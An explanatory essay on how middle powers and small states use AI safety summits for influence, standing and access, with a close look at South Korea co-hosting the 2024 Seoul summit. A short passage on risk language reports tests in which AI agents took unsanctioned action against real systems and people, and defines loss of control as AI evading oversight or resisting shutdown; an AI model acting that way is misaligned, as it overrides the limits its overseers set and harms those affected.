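# Middle-power diplomacy and the strategic adoption of frontier AI safety agendas

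## What are middle powers, small states and the frontier AI safety agenda?

A middle power is a state that ranks below the great powers in capability but can still affect international outcomes, usually through coalitions and institutions. Canada, Australia and South Korea are common examples. A small state cannot change the international system alone and depends on rules, institutions and the goodwill of larger states. Scholars of international relations developed both terms to write about subjects such as arms control, trade and peacekeeping. The terms now also appear in writing about artificial intelligence, because governments without a leading domestic AI developer have done much of the diplomacy on the dangers of AI.

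The best-known part of that diplomacy is a series of summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland plans to host the next in Geneva in 2027. The texts from these summits differ a good deal in how they describe the danger.

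American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, yet neither country has hosted a meeting in the series. Saying that middle powers host such meetings explains this only if "middle power" means more than "state that hosts meetings", and scholars have struggled to define it that way.

### Four definitions of a middle power

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the idea of a middle power to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat, who described a class of states between the great and the small, each strong enough to stand "without the need of help from others". *Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023) credits the modern term to Canadian officials, who used it to claim a higher status for their country while governments were negotiating the creation of the United Nations. Canada and Australia wanted representation on the Security Council, and argued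 that states which contributed to peace and economic stability deserved more recognition than states with nothing to contribute. Their bid failed, but academics later adopted the term as a category of analysis.

The simplest way to define middle powers is to rank states by economic size, population or military strength and take a band below the top. Realists such as Carsten Holbraad use this method, but it is hard to decide where the band should lie. As Robertson and Carr point out, Canada and Australia usually rank between 8th and 15th on such lists, which is far from the middle of a world with 195 states. Russia and Iran had the 11th and 18th largest economies in 2022, yet almost nobody calls them middle powers. Analysts evidently use other criteria as well. Holbraad himself complained that ranking groups together states that differ in nearly every way that matters.

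In their 1993 book *Relocating Middle Powers*, Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal tried to avoid this problem by identifying middle powers by their behaviour. Such states tend to seek multilateral solutions (ones that many states negotiate together), accept compromise in disputes, and embrace "good international citizenship" (roughly, helping with common problems as well as their own). Robertson and Carr, who want to retire the concept of middle powers, concede that this is still the most popular definition.

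Defining middle powers by their foreign policy is circular. Jordaan (2003), in *The Concept of a Middle Power in International Relations*, credits this point to David Black. The analyst selects states by their foreign policy, identifies features they share, and then uses those features to explain their foreign policy. For example, being a middle power cannot explain why South Korea co-hosted a summit if co-hosting summits is part of how it qualified as one.

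Jordaan kept the conduct test anyway but divided middle powers into two groups. His traditional middle powers, such as Canada, Norway and Australia, are rich, stable and fairly equal social democracies with little influence in their own regions. His emerging middle powers, such as South Africa, Malaysia and Argentina, are recent democracies with large inequalities of wealth and considerable regional influence. The emerging group wants more reform, but he argues that both groups stabilise and legitimise the existing world order, and that a state that fundamentally challenges that order does not qualify. He excluded India because it is a nuclear power outside the West.

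Jordaan also thought that middle powers have an interest in a stable and predictable world whose inequalities favour them, even though they look like good citizens because so much of their foreign policy concerns matters far from home and brings no quick payoff. This makes it harder to sort sincere states from self-interested ones, since a government could want stability for its own benefit and also sincerely fear a catastrophe that would destroy that stability. Robertson and Carr report that by 2017 Jordaan had concluded that attempts to reform the concept of a middle power had failed, and that scholars should keep the term for mid-sized states that actively support the liberal order.

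It is also unclear whether middle powers still behave as Cooper, Higgott and Nossal described. Robertson and Carr examined six states that call themselves middle powers (Australia, Canada, Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea and Turkey) over roughly two decades. They found that all six had become less global in outlook and less active in multilateral bodies, and they found little evidence of good citizenship. Nossal had written in 1998 that Canada now practised "pinchpenny diplomacy". Robertson and Carr noted that South Korea supported Ukraine but supplied no lethal weapons, and that in early 2023 its leaders talked publicly about abandoning the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

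These are selected episodes, and Robertson and Carr admit that some of the evidence contradicts their argument. Their article came out in July 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit, which is the sort of conduct they thought was fading. They did allow for something like it, writing that South Korea had led short normative campaigns on green energy, each of which lasted for a single administration.

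Constructivists, who study how ideas and identities shape politics, instead define a middle power by its self-image, as a state that claims to be one and tries to act like one. *Imagining middle powers* (Patience, 2014) described a growing number of states that cannot claim great-power rank, resist the label of small power, and imagine themselves as something in between. In 2013 Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Australia formed a group called MIKTA around this identity, having found no place in the G8 or among the BRIC countries. According to Robertson and Carr, successive South Korean administrations have used the label since 2003 without settling what it means. It has variously meant a state pivotal to global institutions and a country situated between China and the United States.

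Critics complain that the term "middle power" is worth very little if a state can become one by saying so, as Andrew Carr reported in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is Australia a middle power?*. That seems right as a point about definitions. But a state's self-image is still useful evidence of its motives, because a government that keeps announcing its rank presumably cares about it.

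In 2014, Carr proposed defining middle powers by their effect on the international system. He described a middle power as a state that can defend itself but has no great capacity to coerce others, and that can reshape particular parts of the system to suit its interests without changing the overall structure. He thought Australia qualified because it could probably defend itself and had helped to change international arrangements on economic, security and environmental questions. Carr conceded that the benchmark was imprecise. A bigger problem is that an observer can apply it only after the event. By 2023, Carr had joined Robertson in arguing for giving up the concept of middle powers. They cite scholars who find "remarkably little evidence" that middle-power diplomacy has any discernible effect.

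In *Defining Middle Powers*, published on his site Junotane in 2017, Robertson argued that the term remains unsettled because people who define it are often less interested in what a middle power is than in persuasion and influence. An official who defines "middle power" to include his own country is trying to gain something by doing so. The number of definitions has not shrunk since then. Nazala, in *Middle and Emerging Power in Foreign Policy Analysis*, counts six approaches, some of which conflict.

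When studying motives, it is safest to define middle powers by their rank and influence, not their conduct. Under this definition, a middle power ranks below the great powers but can still get things done with others. This leaves open whether it behaves well, and why.

### Small states

Keohane (1969), in *Lilliputians' Dilemmas*, avoids the problem of rank by classifying states according to what their leaders believe they can do. Leaders of a great power think it can have a large, perhaps decisive, effect on the international system alone. Leaders of a secondary power think it can have some effect alone. Leaders of a middle power expect it to achieve little alone but something in a small group or through an international institution. Leaders of a small power believe it can make no significant difference, either alone or in a small group. The distinction between middle and small powers therefore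 depends on whether leaders expect to have an effect by working with a few other states.

Most scholars since then have found it easier to define small states by population. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2017), in *Small State Foreign Policy*, report that academic definitions usually set the upper limit at 10 or 15 million inhabitants, though some go as high as 30 million. More than half of the members of the United Nations have fewer than 10 million. They also explain that small states strongly favour multilateral organisations because the power gap between members narrows inside them, diplomacy costs less than dealing with every capital separately, and the rules bind large members too.

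Small states have few diplomats and cannot keep experts on every issue, so the successful ones focus on a few, where they build influence out of proportion to their size. This strategy has limits. Early in the Cold War, the United States refused Iceland access to American intelligence because Iceland could not store it safely. A small state that asks to examine an unreleased AI model may well be refused for the same reason.

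Some scholars would drop the term "small state" altogether. Long (2017), in *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship*, argued that half a century of definitions had produced more fragmentation than consensus, and that researchers should study unequal relationships instead of a class of small states. Mexico, with 113 million people and the eleventh-largest economy when he wrote, is not small, but its relationship with the United States is very unequal. Long still agreed with Keohane that if Lilliputians can tie up Gulliver, they "must be studied as carefully as the giant".

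Long's later book, *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (2022), turned this into three things for a small state to check before it tries to influence a great power: how far its goal departs from the great power's current policy, how much policymakers there care about the issue, and whether they agree among themselves. Regardless of its population, a small state can therefore have good prospects on one issue and poor ones on another, or lose its opening when the government changes in Washington.

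### Middle powers in the AI economy

Writers on AI governance have borrowed the term "middle power" and changed its meaning. Their definition starts from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) at a given time. The cutoff for frontier models is partly a convention. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model that serves as a base for other systems) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

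Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, used "middle powers" in 2025 to mean the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) thought this too narrow in their working paper, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. It would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. They instead define an AI middle power by its place in the AI economy, as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model at the point of creation, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models there.

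A jurisdiction "hosts no frontier developer" if no company headquartered there has trained a model above the California line, according to published estimates of training compute as of 30 July 2026. Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though below the line. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its head office in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company. The UK is therefore an AI middle power only if a developer's location is determined by where its parent company is based.

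The table below applies all five definitions to six states. The entries on conduct and self-image for South Korea and Canada draw on Robertson and Carr. Jordaan classified Canada, Norway and India by conduct, and the last column applies Schwab and colleagues' test. The other entries are judgements, and those on effect are the most open to argument.

| State | Rank in capability | Conduct | Self-image | Effect on the system | Place in the AI economy |
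|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Middle | Middle, disputed | Middle | Middle, in coalitions | AI middle power |
| Canada | Middle | Traditional middle, disputed | Middle | Middle, in coalitions | AI middle power, near the line |
| Norway | Small by population | Traditional middle | Usually small | Middle on a few issues | No frontier developer; not in the sample of twenty |
| Singapore | Small by population | Partly middle | Small | Middle on a few issues | AI middle power |
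| India | Great, or close to it | Excluded | Aspiring great power | Above middle | AI middle power |
| United Kingdom | Great, or just below | Partly middle | Great, or just below | Above middle | AI middle power, if DeepMind counts as American |

Norway and Singapore have populations of similar size, and both have more influence than that would suggest. But Jordaan's version of the conduct test favours Norway, because he expected middle powers to support the spread of liberal democracy. India and the UK both have nuclear weapons. India also has the world's largest population, and the UK has a permanent seat on the Security Council. Older theories of middle powers were not about such states, so conclusions drawn from Canadian peacekeeping may not apply to them.

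The summit hosts (the UK, South Korea, France, India and Switzerland) are all in the sample of AI middle powers, but only South Korea is also a middle power in the older sense. France ranks with the UK, and Switzerland, with about nine million people, is a small state. South Korea is therefore the best case for testing older theories of middle powers on AI safety diplomacy. The AI definition alone does not explain why these states became hosts, because it covers many countries, from Kenya to France, and most of them have never hosted an AI summit.

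### The safety agenda and two kinds of risk language

The frontier AI safety agenda is a set of policies aimed at preventing severe harm from the most capable models. One of these is pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before its developer releases it. Capability thresholds require a developer to add safeguards or stop once a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Incident reporting obliges companies to tell an authority when something goes badly wrong. International verification would let one country check that developers in another are keeping to agreed limits. Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

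Governments describe the dangers of AI in two ways. Catastrophic-risk language refers to possible mass harm or loss of human control. Responsible-AI language covers bias, privacy, jobs and other harms from particular uses, such as a hiring program that marks down women. Catastrophic-risk language sounds more alarming, and it mostly concerns what a model can do, whoever is using it, whereas responsible-AI language concerns applications and the people who run them.

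The G20's 2019 AI principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics dealt with AI systems in general and based any distinctions between them on context of use. According to Schwab and colleagues, the G7's 2023 Hiroshima process was the first multilateral instrument to set its scope by capability, singling out "the most advanced AI systems".

Schwab and colleagues' survey used a method for identifying provisions about dangers specific to general-purpose models that also works for diplomatic texts. They looked for either of two dangers that, they reasoned, narrow AI systems do not pose. One is loss of control, which covers systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, that evade human oversight, or that recursively improve themselves. The other is significant help to anyone developing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By this rule, a summit declaration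 that names either danger uses catastrophic-risk language. The rule is a little narrow for declarations, since a large cyberattack on power grids or hospitals could also do mass harm. Phrases such as "safe and trustworthy AI" fit either vocabulary, and diplomats may like them for that reason.

They also separated provisions that act on a danger from those that only mention it as background. This distinction matters for summit texts because a preamble can warn of catastrophe without committing anyone to anything, while an operative paragraph can ask governments to test for a particular danger.

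When the summits began in 2023, concern about loss of control rested largely on argument, but there is now more evidence for it. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. None of this amounts to a catastrophe, but governments that use the stronger language can now cite these incidents.

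A state without a frontier developer can act on bias or privacy because its courts and regulators can reach the banks, employers and platforms that use AI. It has much less influence over what a company in California trains a model to do. It gives up little by calling for limits on frontier models, since those limits would fall mainly on other countries' companies. But its people are exposed to whatever those models do, and it has no say in how anyone builds them, so it also has good reason to be afraid.

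## What does a state gain by hosting and convening?

A government that fears frontier AI has a reason to want rules for it, but it can argue for them as well as a guest at a summit as it could as the host, without paying for the venue, the security and the months of preparation. A government that hosts must therefore think the summit would go worse if another state ran it, or expect to gain something that its guests do not.

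Protection through rules is a real benefit, but it does not explain well why a state would host. Thorhallsson and Steinsson argue that small states favour multilateral bodies partly because these bodies constrain large states. But a rule that made American developers test their models before release would protect the Portuguese as much as South Koreans, even if South Korea had paid to host the talks and Portugal had paid nothing. Economists call such protection a public good, and they expect each state to wait for another to provide it. A government might still host if it believed that nobody else would act, or that it could get a stronger rule by running the meeting itself.

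Protection is also slow to arrive. The AI summits have produced non-binding declarations and voluntary commitments. The host spends money now on the chance that a binding rule will follow and that the states with the leading developers will accept it. If those states refuse, the host gets no protection. The other possible gains go mainly to the host, and most arrive sooner.

### The power of the chair

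Governments in a negotiation hide what they would settle for, because admitting it weakens their bargaining position. As a result, they can miss an agreement that all of them would prefer to no agreement. Tallberg, in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006), asked why states respond to such problems by giving a chair control of the process, and how the chair uses that control. A chair manages the agenda, brokers compromises and represents the group to outsiders. It also hears in private what each side wants, and often writes the draft. In his book on the European Union, Tallberg argued that chairs use these powers both to make agreement more likely and to favour the outcome they prefer.

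A chair can broker an agreement and steer it toward its own preference at the same time. Suppose delegates disagree about how strongly a declaration should describe catastrophic risk, on a scale from 0 (no mention) to 10 (a demand for binding limits). One group will sign nothing above 6, and another will sign nothing below 3. Any text between 3 and 6 can pass, but only the chair knows this, because both groups have told it their limits in confidence. A chair that wants strong language can table a draft at 6, and one that wants weak language can table a draft at 3. Either draft will win unanimous agreement and earn the chair a reputation for skill. But if one group's ceiling were 3 and the other's floor were 6, no draft would satisfy both, even if the chair knew their limits.

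Blavoukos and Bourantonis attribute two resources to chairs. One is private information, and the other is political capital, which comes from the chair's legitimacy, authority and political support.

Tallberg tested his theory on negotiations that Germany and France chaired while holding the EU's rotating presidency. France chaired the treaty talks of 2000 and ended them with as many votes in the Council as Germany, which had over 20 million more people. That fits the theory, though France could have vetoed the treaty even if another state had chaired the talks.

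It is unclear how well these findings apply to AI summits. Tallberg himself asked how far the EU case generalizes to chairs elsewhere, since EU members have delegated extensive powers to their presidency. The host of an AI summit has no such mandate, though it has more freedom over the guest list and the programme, and it can publish a chair's summary in its own name alongside the agreed text, as the UK did at Bletchley. But its guests can decline to sign the agreed text, as the United States and the UK did in Paris in February 2025.

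A chair can also lose negotiators' trust by pursuing its own interests too openly. According to Walker and Biedenkopf's (2020) study of global climate talks, *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, negotiators let a chair go beyond procedure and mediate only when they trust it to be competent and to act in good faith and in everyone's interest. Denmark lost that trust while presiding over the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, after a newspaper published a Danish draft that many developing countries thought favoured rich ones. The conference took note of an accord that a smaller group had negotiated, but did not adopt it. Denmark paid for a very large meeting that damaged its reputation as a host.

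### Brokerage between rivals

A broker helps parties who cannot easily deal with each other. It gives up some freedom to take sides, and in return both parties have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The arrangement fails when the rivals prefer to talk directly or when one of them demands loyalty. South Korea, an American ally whose companies sell a great deal to China, looks well placed for this role.

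*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) makes the fullest case that middle powers act as brokers in AI governance. Tran calls them "technological swing states", states with real technical capacity that neither Washington nor Beijing can take for granted. The argument is that AI models are opaque, both because even developers cannot fully explain why a large model produces a given output and because companies and governments have commercial and security reasons to keep the details secret. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certification and disclosure. Middle powers can design those procedures, or use the uncertainty to put off choosing a side.

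Tran identifies a strategy for each of three states. South Korea delays and hedges. Singapore aligns selectively. It works with different partners on different tasks and builds governance frameworks compatible with several of them. India translates between groups of states that want different rules and tries to change what the rules are about. At the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, for example, it used its control of the agenda to promote the phrase "AI for All", which drew attention to development and inclusion.

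Tran then describes their positions in terms from network theory. Tran associates Singapore, a regional hub, with degree centrality, which counts a state's direct ties. South Korea has close ties to both great powers, and Tran associates it with eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to ties with well-connected partners. India is associated with betweenness centrality, which measures how often a state lies on the shortest path between two others. Tran uses these terms descriptively and does not calculate the scores.

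Of these measures, only betweenness captures brokerage, and Tran credits South Korea with a different one. Tran also stresses that the United States and China remain directly connected through trade, supply chains and standards bodies. In a simple network, the shortest path between two directly connected states passes through no third state. India may still connect groups of states that have little contact with each other, but that is different from mediating between Washington and Beijing.

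The evidence on South Korea shows a state bargaining for itself. According to Tran, over half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. When the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023, Seoul negotiated exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American tools to their Chinese factories. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. Seoul needed leverage to win the exemptions, but winning them did not reconcile the United States and China. Tran's account of South Korea omits the Seoul summit, where one would most expect the country to act as a broker.

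India is a stronger case, but Tallberg's theory explains it at least as well. India held the G20 presidency in 2023, so it had the powers of the chair regardless of its position in any network. Tran's evidence that India changed other states' preferences is that they began to refer to development when discussing AI, but diplomats can adopt a host's language without changing what they want.

Tran acknowledges these limits and describes the method as a "logic of fit" between a state's position and its conduct, rather than a full causal theory. Tran also does not examine whether governments intended the effects described, so the paper provides little evidence about their motives.

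The summits' clearest success in bringing rivals together came at Bletchley, where the United States and China signed the same declaration. But the host, Britain, is one of Washington's closest allies, not a swing state. American and Chinese officials also held their own talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. A host can put rivals in the same room, which has some value, but there is little sign so far that they need it as a go-between.

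### Standing and the "good state"

A state's standing is the rank and respect that other states grant it. Beaumont (2025), in *Rational Illusions*, reports that scholars have settled on defining it as "collective beliefs about rank in a given hierarchy". On this definition, a government cannot award itself standing, because standing depends on what others believe. Standing is also scarce, since one state moves up a ranking only if another moves down.

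Most research on status seeking used to concern great powers, and often their wars. *Small states status seeking* (2014), edited by Benjamin de Carvalho and Iver Neumann, examines Norway instead. As Røren (2018) summarises the reasoning in a *Book review*, small states cannot compete for supremacy, so status is often "the only game in town" for them. Norway seeks it by trying to win recognition from the major powers as a good, reliable partner and an honest broker. The contributors look for this motive in national defence, climate policy and the management of Arctic resources, as well as in Norway's better-known peace work. Røren notes that the book avoids broad generalisations. It offers a way of studying other states but does not establish that they behave like Norway.

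Neumann developed the idea further with Halvard Leira, the American scholar William Wohlforth and others. *Today's Status Seekers*, an article from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), presents their work to general readers. In it, Leira says that position in international society depends far more on status than on power, and that a country like Norway can gain by "doing the right things". Norway's aid budget, about 1 per cent of GDP, and its peace mediation have allowed it to speak with some authority.

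A good state in this sense wants a high rank among its peers, which for Norway are rich democracies such as Sweden, Denmark, Canada and the Netherlands. It also wants great powers to notice it, because their public praise can raise a small state's rank.

Social psychologists distinguish three ways to improve one's status, and states can use all three in diplomacy. In mobility, a state copies the conduct of those above it, for instance by taking on responsibility for international order. In competition, it tries to beat its peers on a measure they already accept, such as aid as a share of national income. In creativity, it persuades others to value something it already does well. AI summits are especially useful for creativity, because a country that cannot build the best model can try to persuade others that testing models, or getting countries to agree on tests, counts as leadership in AI.

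The rewards shrink as more states receive them. President Obama said that Norway "punches above its weight", and he said the same of Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and the Philippines. Hosting an AI summit probably loses value in the same way, since each new host is less distinctive than the last.

*Norm Entrepreneurs* (Ingebritsen, 2002) puts more weight on the standards that such states promote. A norm entrepreneur promotes a new standard of proper conduct and persuades others to accept it. Ingebritsen argued that Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Iceland, all militarily weak and economically dependent, deliberately do this in environmental politics, conflict resolution and aid. She called their influence "social power", meaning that they offer other states alternative models of engagement. *Scandinavia in World Politics* (Ingebritsen, 2006) credits the region's success to its legitimacy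 and its domestic politics. This suggests that the strategy could fail if a government ignores at home the standard it promotes abroad, because others would then have an easy reason to dismiss it.

Ingebritsen's theory and the theory of the good state mostly predict the same conduct. A government would host conferences about a norm whether it believed in the norm or wanted credit for believing in it. One official can also have both motives, as several Norwegian foreign ministers did.

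### What Norway gained from peace mediation

Norway had a reputation for peace work long before it had much influence. In his 1895 will, Alfred Nobel gave a committee chosen by the Norwegian parliament the job of awarding his peace prize, which was luck that no other state can copy. But Norway also earned its later role as a mediator in the Middle East, partly by sending 21,000 soldiers to serve with the UN force in Lebanon between 1978 and 1997.

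By then Jan Egeland, a Norwegian diplomat, had supplied a theory for the policy, arguing that a small state could play a moral role that the United States could not, because American interests were too many and too tangled. In 1993 Norway hosted secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the first Oslo Accord. In September the Norwegian foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, joined Bill Clinton, Yitzhak Rabin and Yasser Arafat on the White House lawn.

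Mediation itself cost Norway little. The foreign ministry's peace and reconciliation unit, set up in 2004, had about ten employees and an annual budget of $75 million, or roughly $16 for each Norwegian. Norway mainly gained access to ministers of more powerful states. Jan Petersen had criticised the policy in opposition, but after becoming foreign minister in 2001 he found that his British and American counterparts, Jack Straw and Colin Powell, wanted to talk to him about Sri Lanka, where Norway was mediating. "Peace processes make us interesting," he told a seminar in 2002, adding that Norway needed "a few products like that".

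Access also brought obligations. Knut Vollebæk, an earlier foreign minister, recalled that Madeleine Albright, then the US secretary of state, asked Norway to work on Haiti. He was not keen to, but thought it unwise to refuse. Once Norway had made itself useful, he could raise other subjects with her, including salmon, a major Norwegian export. Vollebæk said the policy expressed a moral attitude and was also Realpolitik, and he did not seem to find this contradictory.

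Norway gained much of the benefit of convening peace talks while they were still going on, although the Oslo Accords did not bring a lasting peace and the Sri Lankan talks collapsed. A convenor gets its meetings and publicity at the start, but the results of the negotiation may take a decade to become clear. Similarly, the host of an AI safety summit gets credit long before anyone can tell whether the declaration made a model safer.

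It is hard to tell how much Norway has gained from convening, because it is also very rich, belongs to NATO, and has sent effective forces to American-led operations. When Obama praised Norway in 2011, he singled out its pilots in Libya. It is also hard to identify cases where Norway's access to other states changed their decisions.

### Is prestige an illusion?

Petersen and Vollebæk were confident that peace work had raised Norway's standing, but Mercer (2017), in *The Illusion of International Prestige*, gives reason to doubt such confidence. He argues that leaders do not analyse their own country's prestige, because they feel they already know it. When they are proud or ashamed of something the country has done, they treat that feeling as evidence of what foreigners think.

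Mercer also argues that leaders discount other states' prestige because they have political and psychological incentives to explain a foreign government's conduct in ways that earn it no admiration. For example, a rival could say that South Korea hosted an AI summit to please Washington, and a friend could say that any responsible ally would have done the same. If every government reasons like this, each believes it has won respect that the others do not feel. *The Illusion of International Prestige* concludes that states "should not chase what they cannot catch".

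Mercer's evidence comes from the South African War of 1899–1902, which Britain won. As Beaumont recounts, some of the British elite thought that winning a war so far away had clearly raised the country's status, while others thought that its "uncivilized" tactics had lowered it. Since they disagreed even about their own country's status, it is hard to believe that they were perceiving a shared international judgment.

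Mercer's evidence from one war fought by one great power is thin support for a claim about all states, and the space race is hard to reconcile with that claim. *The Dynamics of Prestige Races* reports wide agreement among historians that prestige drove Soviet space policy and pushed the United States to spend over 4 per cent of its federal budget on space and technology at the peak. American leaders evidently gave Soviet prestige some weight, although they also had military reasons to worry about Soviet rockets.

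Mercer may also be looking for evidence of recognition among the wrong states. In a later article in *International Security*, Røren argues that states rarely seek or gain recognition from the international system as a whole, and instead seek it from "social clubs", each with its own criteria for entry and rank. South Korea could rise in status among the dozen or so governments that fund AI testing even if it failed to impress most of the world.

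The best reply to Mercer, however, is that a convenor can benefit without being admired. Petersen's evidence was that Straw and Powell brought up Sri Lanka themselves, which did not depend on his pride. They may have wanted Norway's information without having much respect for Norway. This concedes part of Mercer's argument, since being useful is different from having prestige, but a government can still reasonably spend money on convening if the meetings it gets in return are worth it. Mercer's warning applies more strongly to a government that hosts a summit only to be admired.

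### A display for voters at home

Beaumont replies to Mercer that status claims can work even if foreigners ignore them. Governments and their opponents make up everyday theories of how countries rank and where their own country stands. If voters find such a theory convincing, the government gains legitimacy. When the UK was acquiring a new nuclear weapons system in the 2000s, for example, its government called the country a leader in nuclear disarmament. According to Beaumont, few people abroad recognised this claim, but it helped reassure government supporters who disliked nuclear weapons.

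Beaumont says a speaker may appeal to status by comparing the country with similar ones, by giving it a position such as "leader" or "laggard", or by using sporting metaphors. A minister who says that a summit has put the country in the front rank on AI safety is making such an appeal. We cannot tell from this what the minister personally wants, because a politician with no interest in status may still think that voters care about it.

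For the host, the drawbacks of this display are mainly the time it takes from the leader and the risk that the event embarrasses them. The display can also backfire. In the early 2000s Norway's foreign ministry tried out the label "humanitarian superpower". Norwegians objected, and after 2005 the ministry's diplomats reportedly had instructions to say "humanitarian great power" instead.

### Access to companies and scientists

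The host of an AI summit spends months in contact with the companies that build frontier models and the scientists who study them. For a state without a frontier developer, this contact may be worth more than the summit's declaration. Its officials can learn what the companies expect their next models to do, and they can make requests while executives want the event to go well. At the UK's Bletchley summit, several leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. The UK was setting up an institute that could do the testing, and it commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety.

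There is little research on how much such access is worth, and the British example may overstate its value. Google DeepMind already had its head office in London, and the UK had hired staff who could make use of access to a model. A host without such staff may get little beyond introductions. Access also depends on the companies' continued goodwill, so the more a government values it, the harder it may find it to propose rules the companies dislike.

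### Why AI safety was an open niche

Few states have the resources to seek all these gains on every subject. Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister from 1988 to 1996, popularised the idea of niche diplomacy, in which a state concentrates its diplomatic resources on a few issues where it can lead. A good niche matters to the great powers, takes few resources to enter and has no established leader. Frontier AI safety met these conditions unusually well in 2023 and 2024.

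The field was still new when the Bletchley summit took place, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Foreign ministries had few specialists in the dangers of general-purpose models, so a newcomer had less catching up to do than in arms control, where it would have been decades behind.

No international institution was in charge of frontier AI, so a government could announce a summit on it without first winning election to a board or waiting its turn to chair. By contrast, a state that wants to lead on nuclear safeguards has to work through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has its own staff, board and inspectors. The closest equivalent for AI was the G7's Hiroshima process, but South Korea is not a G7 member.

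A state also did not need a frontier model of its own to contribute. Tran's account of opacity helps explain why, though it is less useful as a theory of brokerage. Tran points out that regulators allowed drugs such as aspirin into wide use without fully understanding how they worked, and relied on trials, monitoring and disclosure instead. If governments have to oversee AI in the same way, a state can contribute by designing tests and procedures. Singapore, for instance, took a leading role at Bletchley while most of Southeast Asia was barely involved. The analogy is limited because a drug regulator can keep a product off the market until it sees the data, whereas most AI testing in 2023 and 2024 depended on developers' consent.

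Having no frontier AI developer could even help a host's credibility. Halvdan Koht, a peace activist who later became Norway's foreign minister, argued that small states were credible agents of change because they were not seeking power. A host with no leading AI company can similarly say that it is not trying to slow down a competitor. This argument is weaker for some countries, such as South Korea, which sells memory chips to the AI industry and so has a large stake in how fast the industry grows.

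The kind of AI risk a state chose to emphasise also affected how much standing it gained. Great powers have traditionally claimed responsibility for international peace and security, and a small state gains most standing when it takes on some of that responsibility. Warnings of mass harm or loss of control make AI a security problem, while concerns such as biased hiring software place it under consumer protection or labour law. A government that wanted standing would therefore have had a reason to prefer catastrophic-risk language even if it had no particular view about the risk, at least while the great powers were taking that language seriously.

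Hosting a summit or founding an AI safety institute distinguished a state less as more states did the same. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up its own scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, so later summit hosts had to compete with a body to which almost every state belongs.

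## Why did South Korea co-host the 2024 Seoul summit?

South Korea's part in the AI summits became public on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the Bletchley Park summit. Michelle Donelan, then British technology secretary, announced in her opening remarks that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France another in a year, according to a Reuters item in The Korea Times, *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023). The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), described a smaller role for South Korea, which had "agreed to co-host a mini virtual summit", while France would host the next in-person summit.

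Both future hosts supplied a statement for the press release. The French presidency's spokesperson mentioned the risks that certain frontier models could cause. South Korea's statement described the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, as "delighted", called the country "a world leader in technologies like AI", and recognised the need for countries to cooperate on safety. Such statements are evidently a poor guide to what a host will do, since France went on to plan a summit with safety as only one of five topics, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

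Lee had already said at Bletchley that governments must secure safety "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology", as The Korea Times reported in *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023). He and President Yoon Suk Yeol, who joined by video, also called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations.

Lee's ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology), published its own account a week later. The English version, *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), has a subheading about South Korea "becoming a global leader in normative discussions on AI". The science ministry described the coming event as an interim review that would also discuss the agenda of "the second summit", so in November 2023 it did not yet count its own meeting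 as the second in the series.

The ministry also reported that many countries asked to meet its delegation once the event was under way because they expected South Korea to lead as the next host. The delegates met counterparts from the EU, the UK, Australia, Singapore, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, among others. They argued for minimal regulation that would not hold back industry, and asked for support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo, though presumably not from Saudi Arabia, whose capital was also bidding.

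### What Britain wanted from a partner

CSIS reports that the participants at Bletchley wanted a summit every six months. France was not going to host for a year, so Britain needed a summit in between to keep the series going. Co-hosting it also let Britain continue as chair, with whatever influence over the agenda and drafts that role brings.

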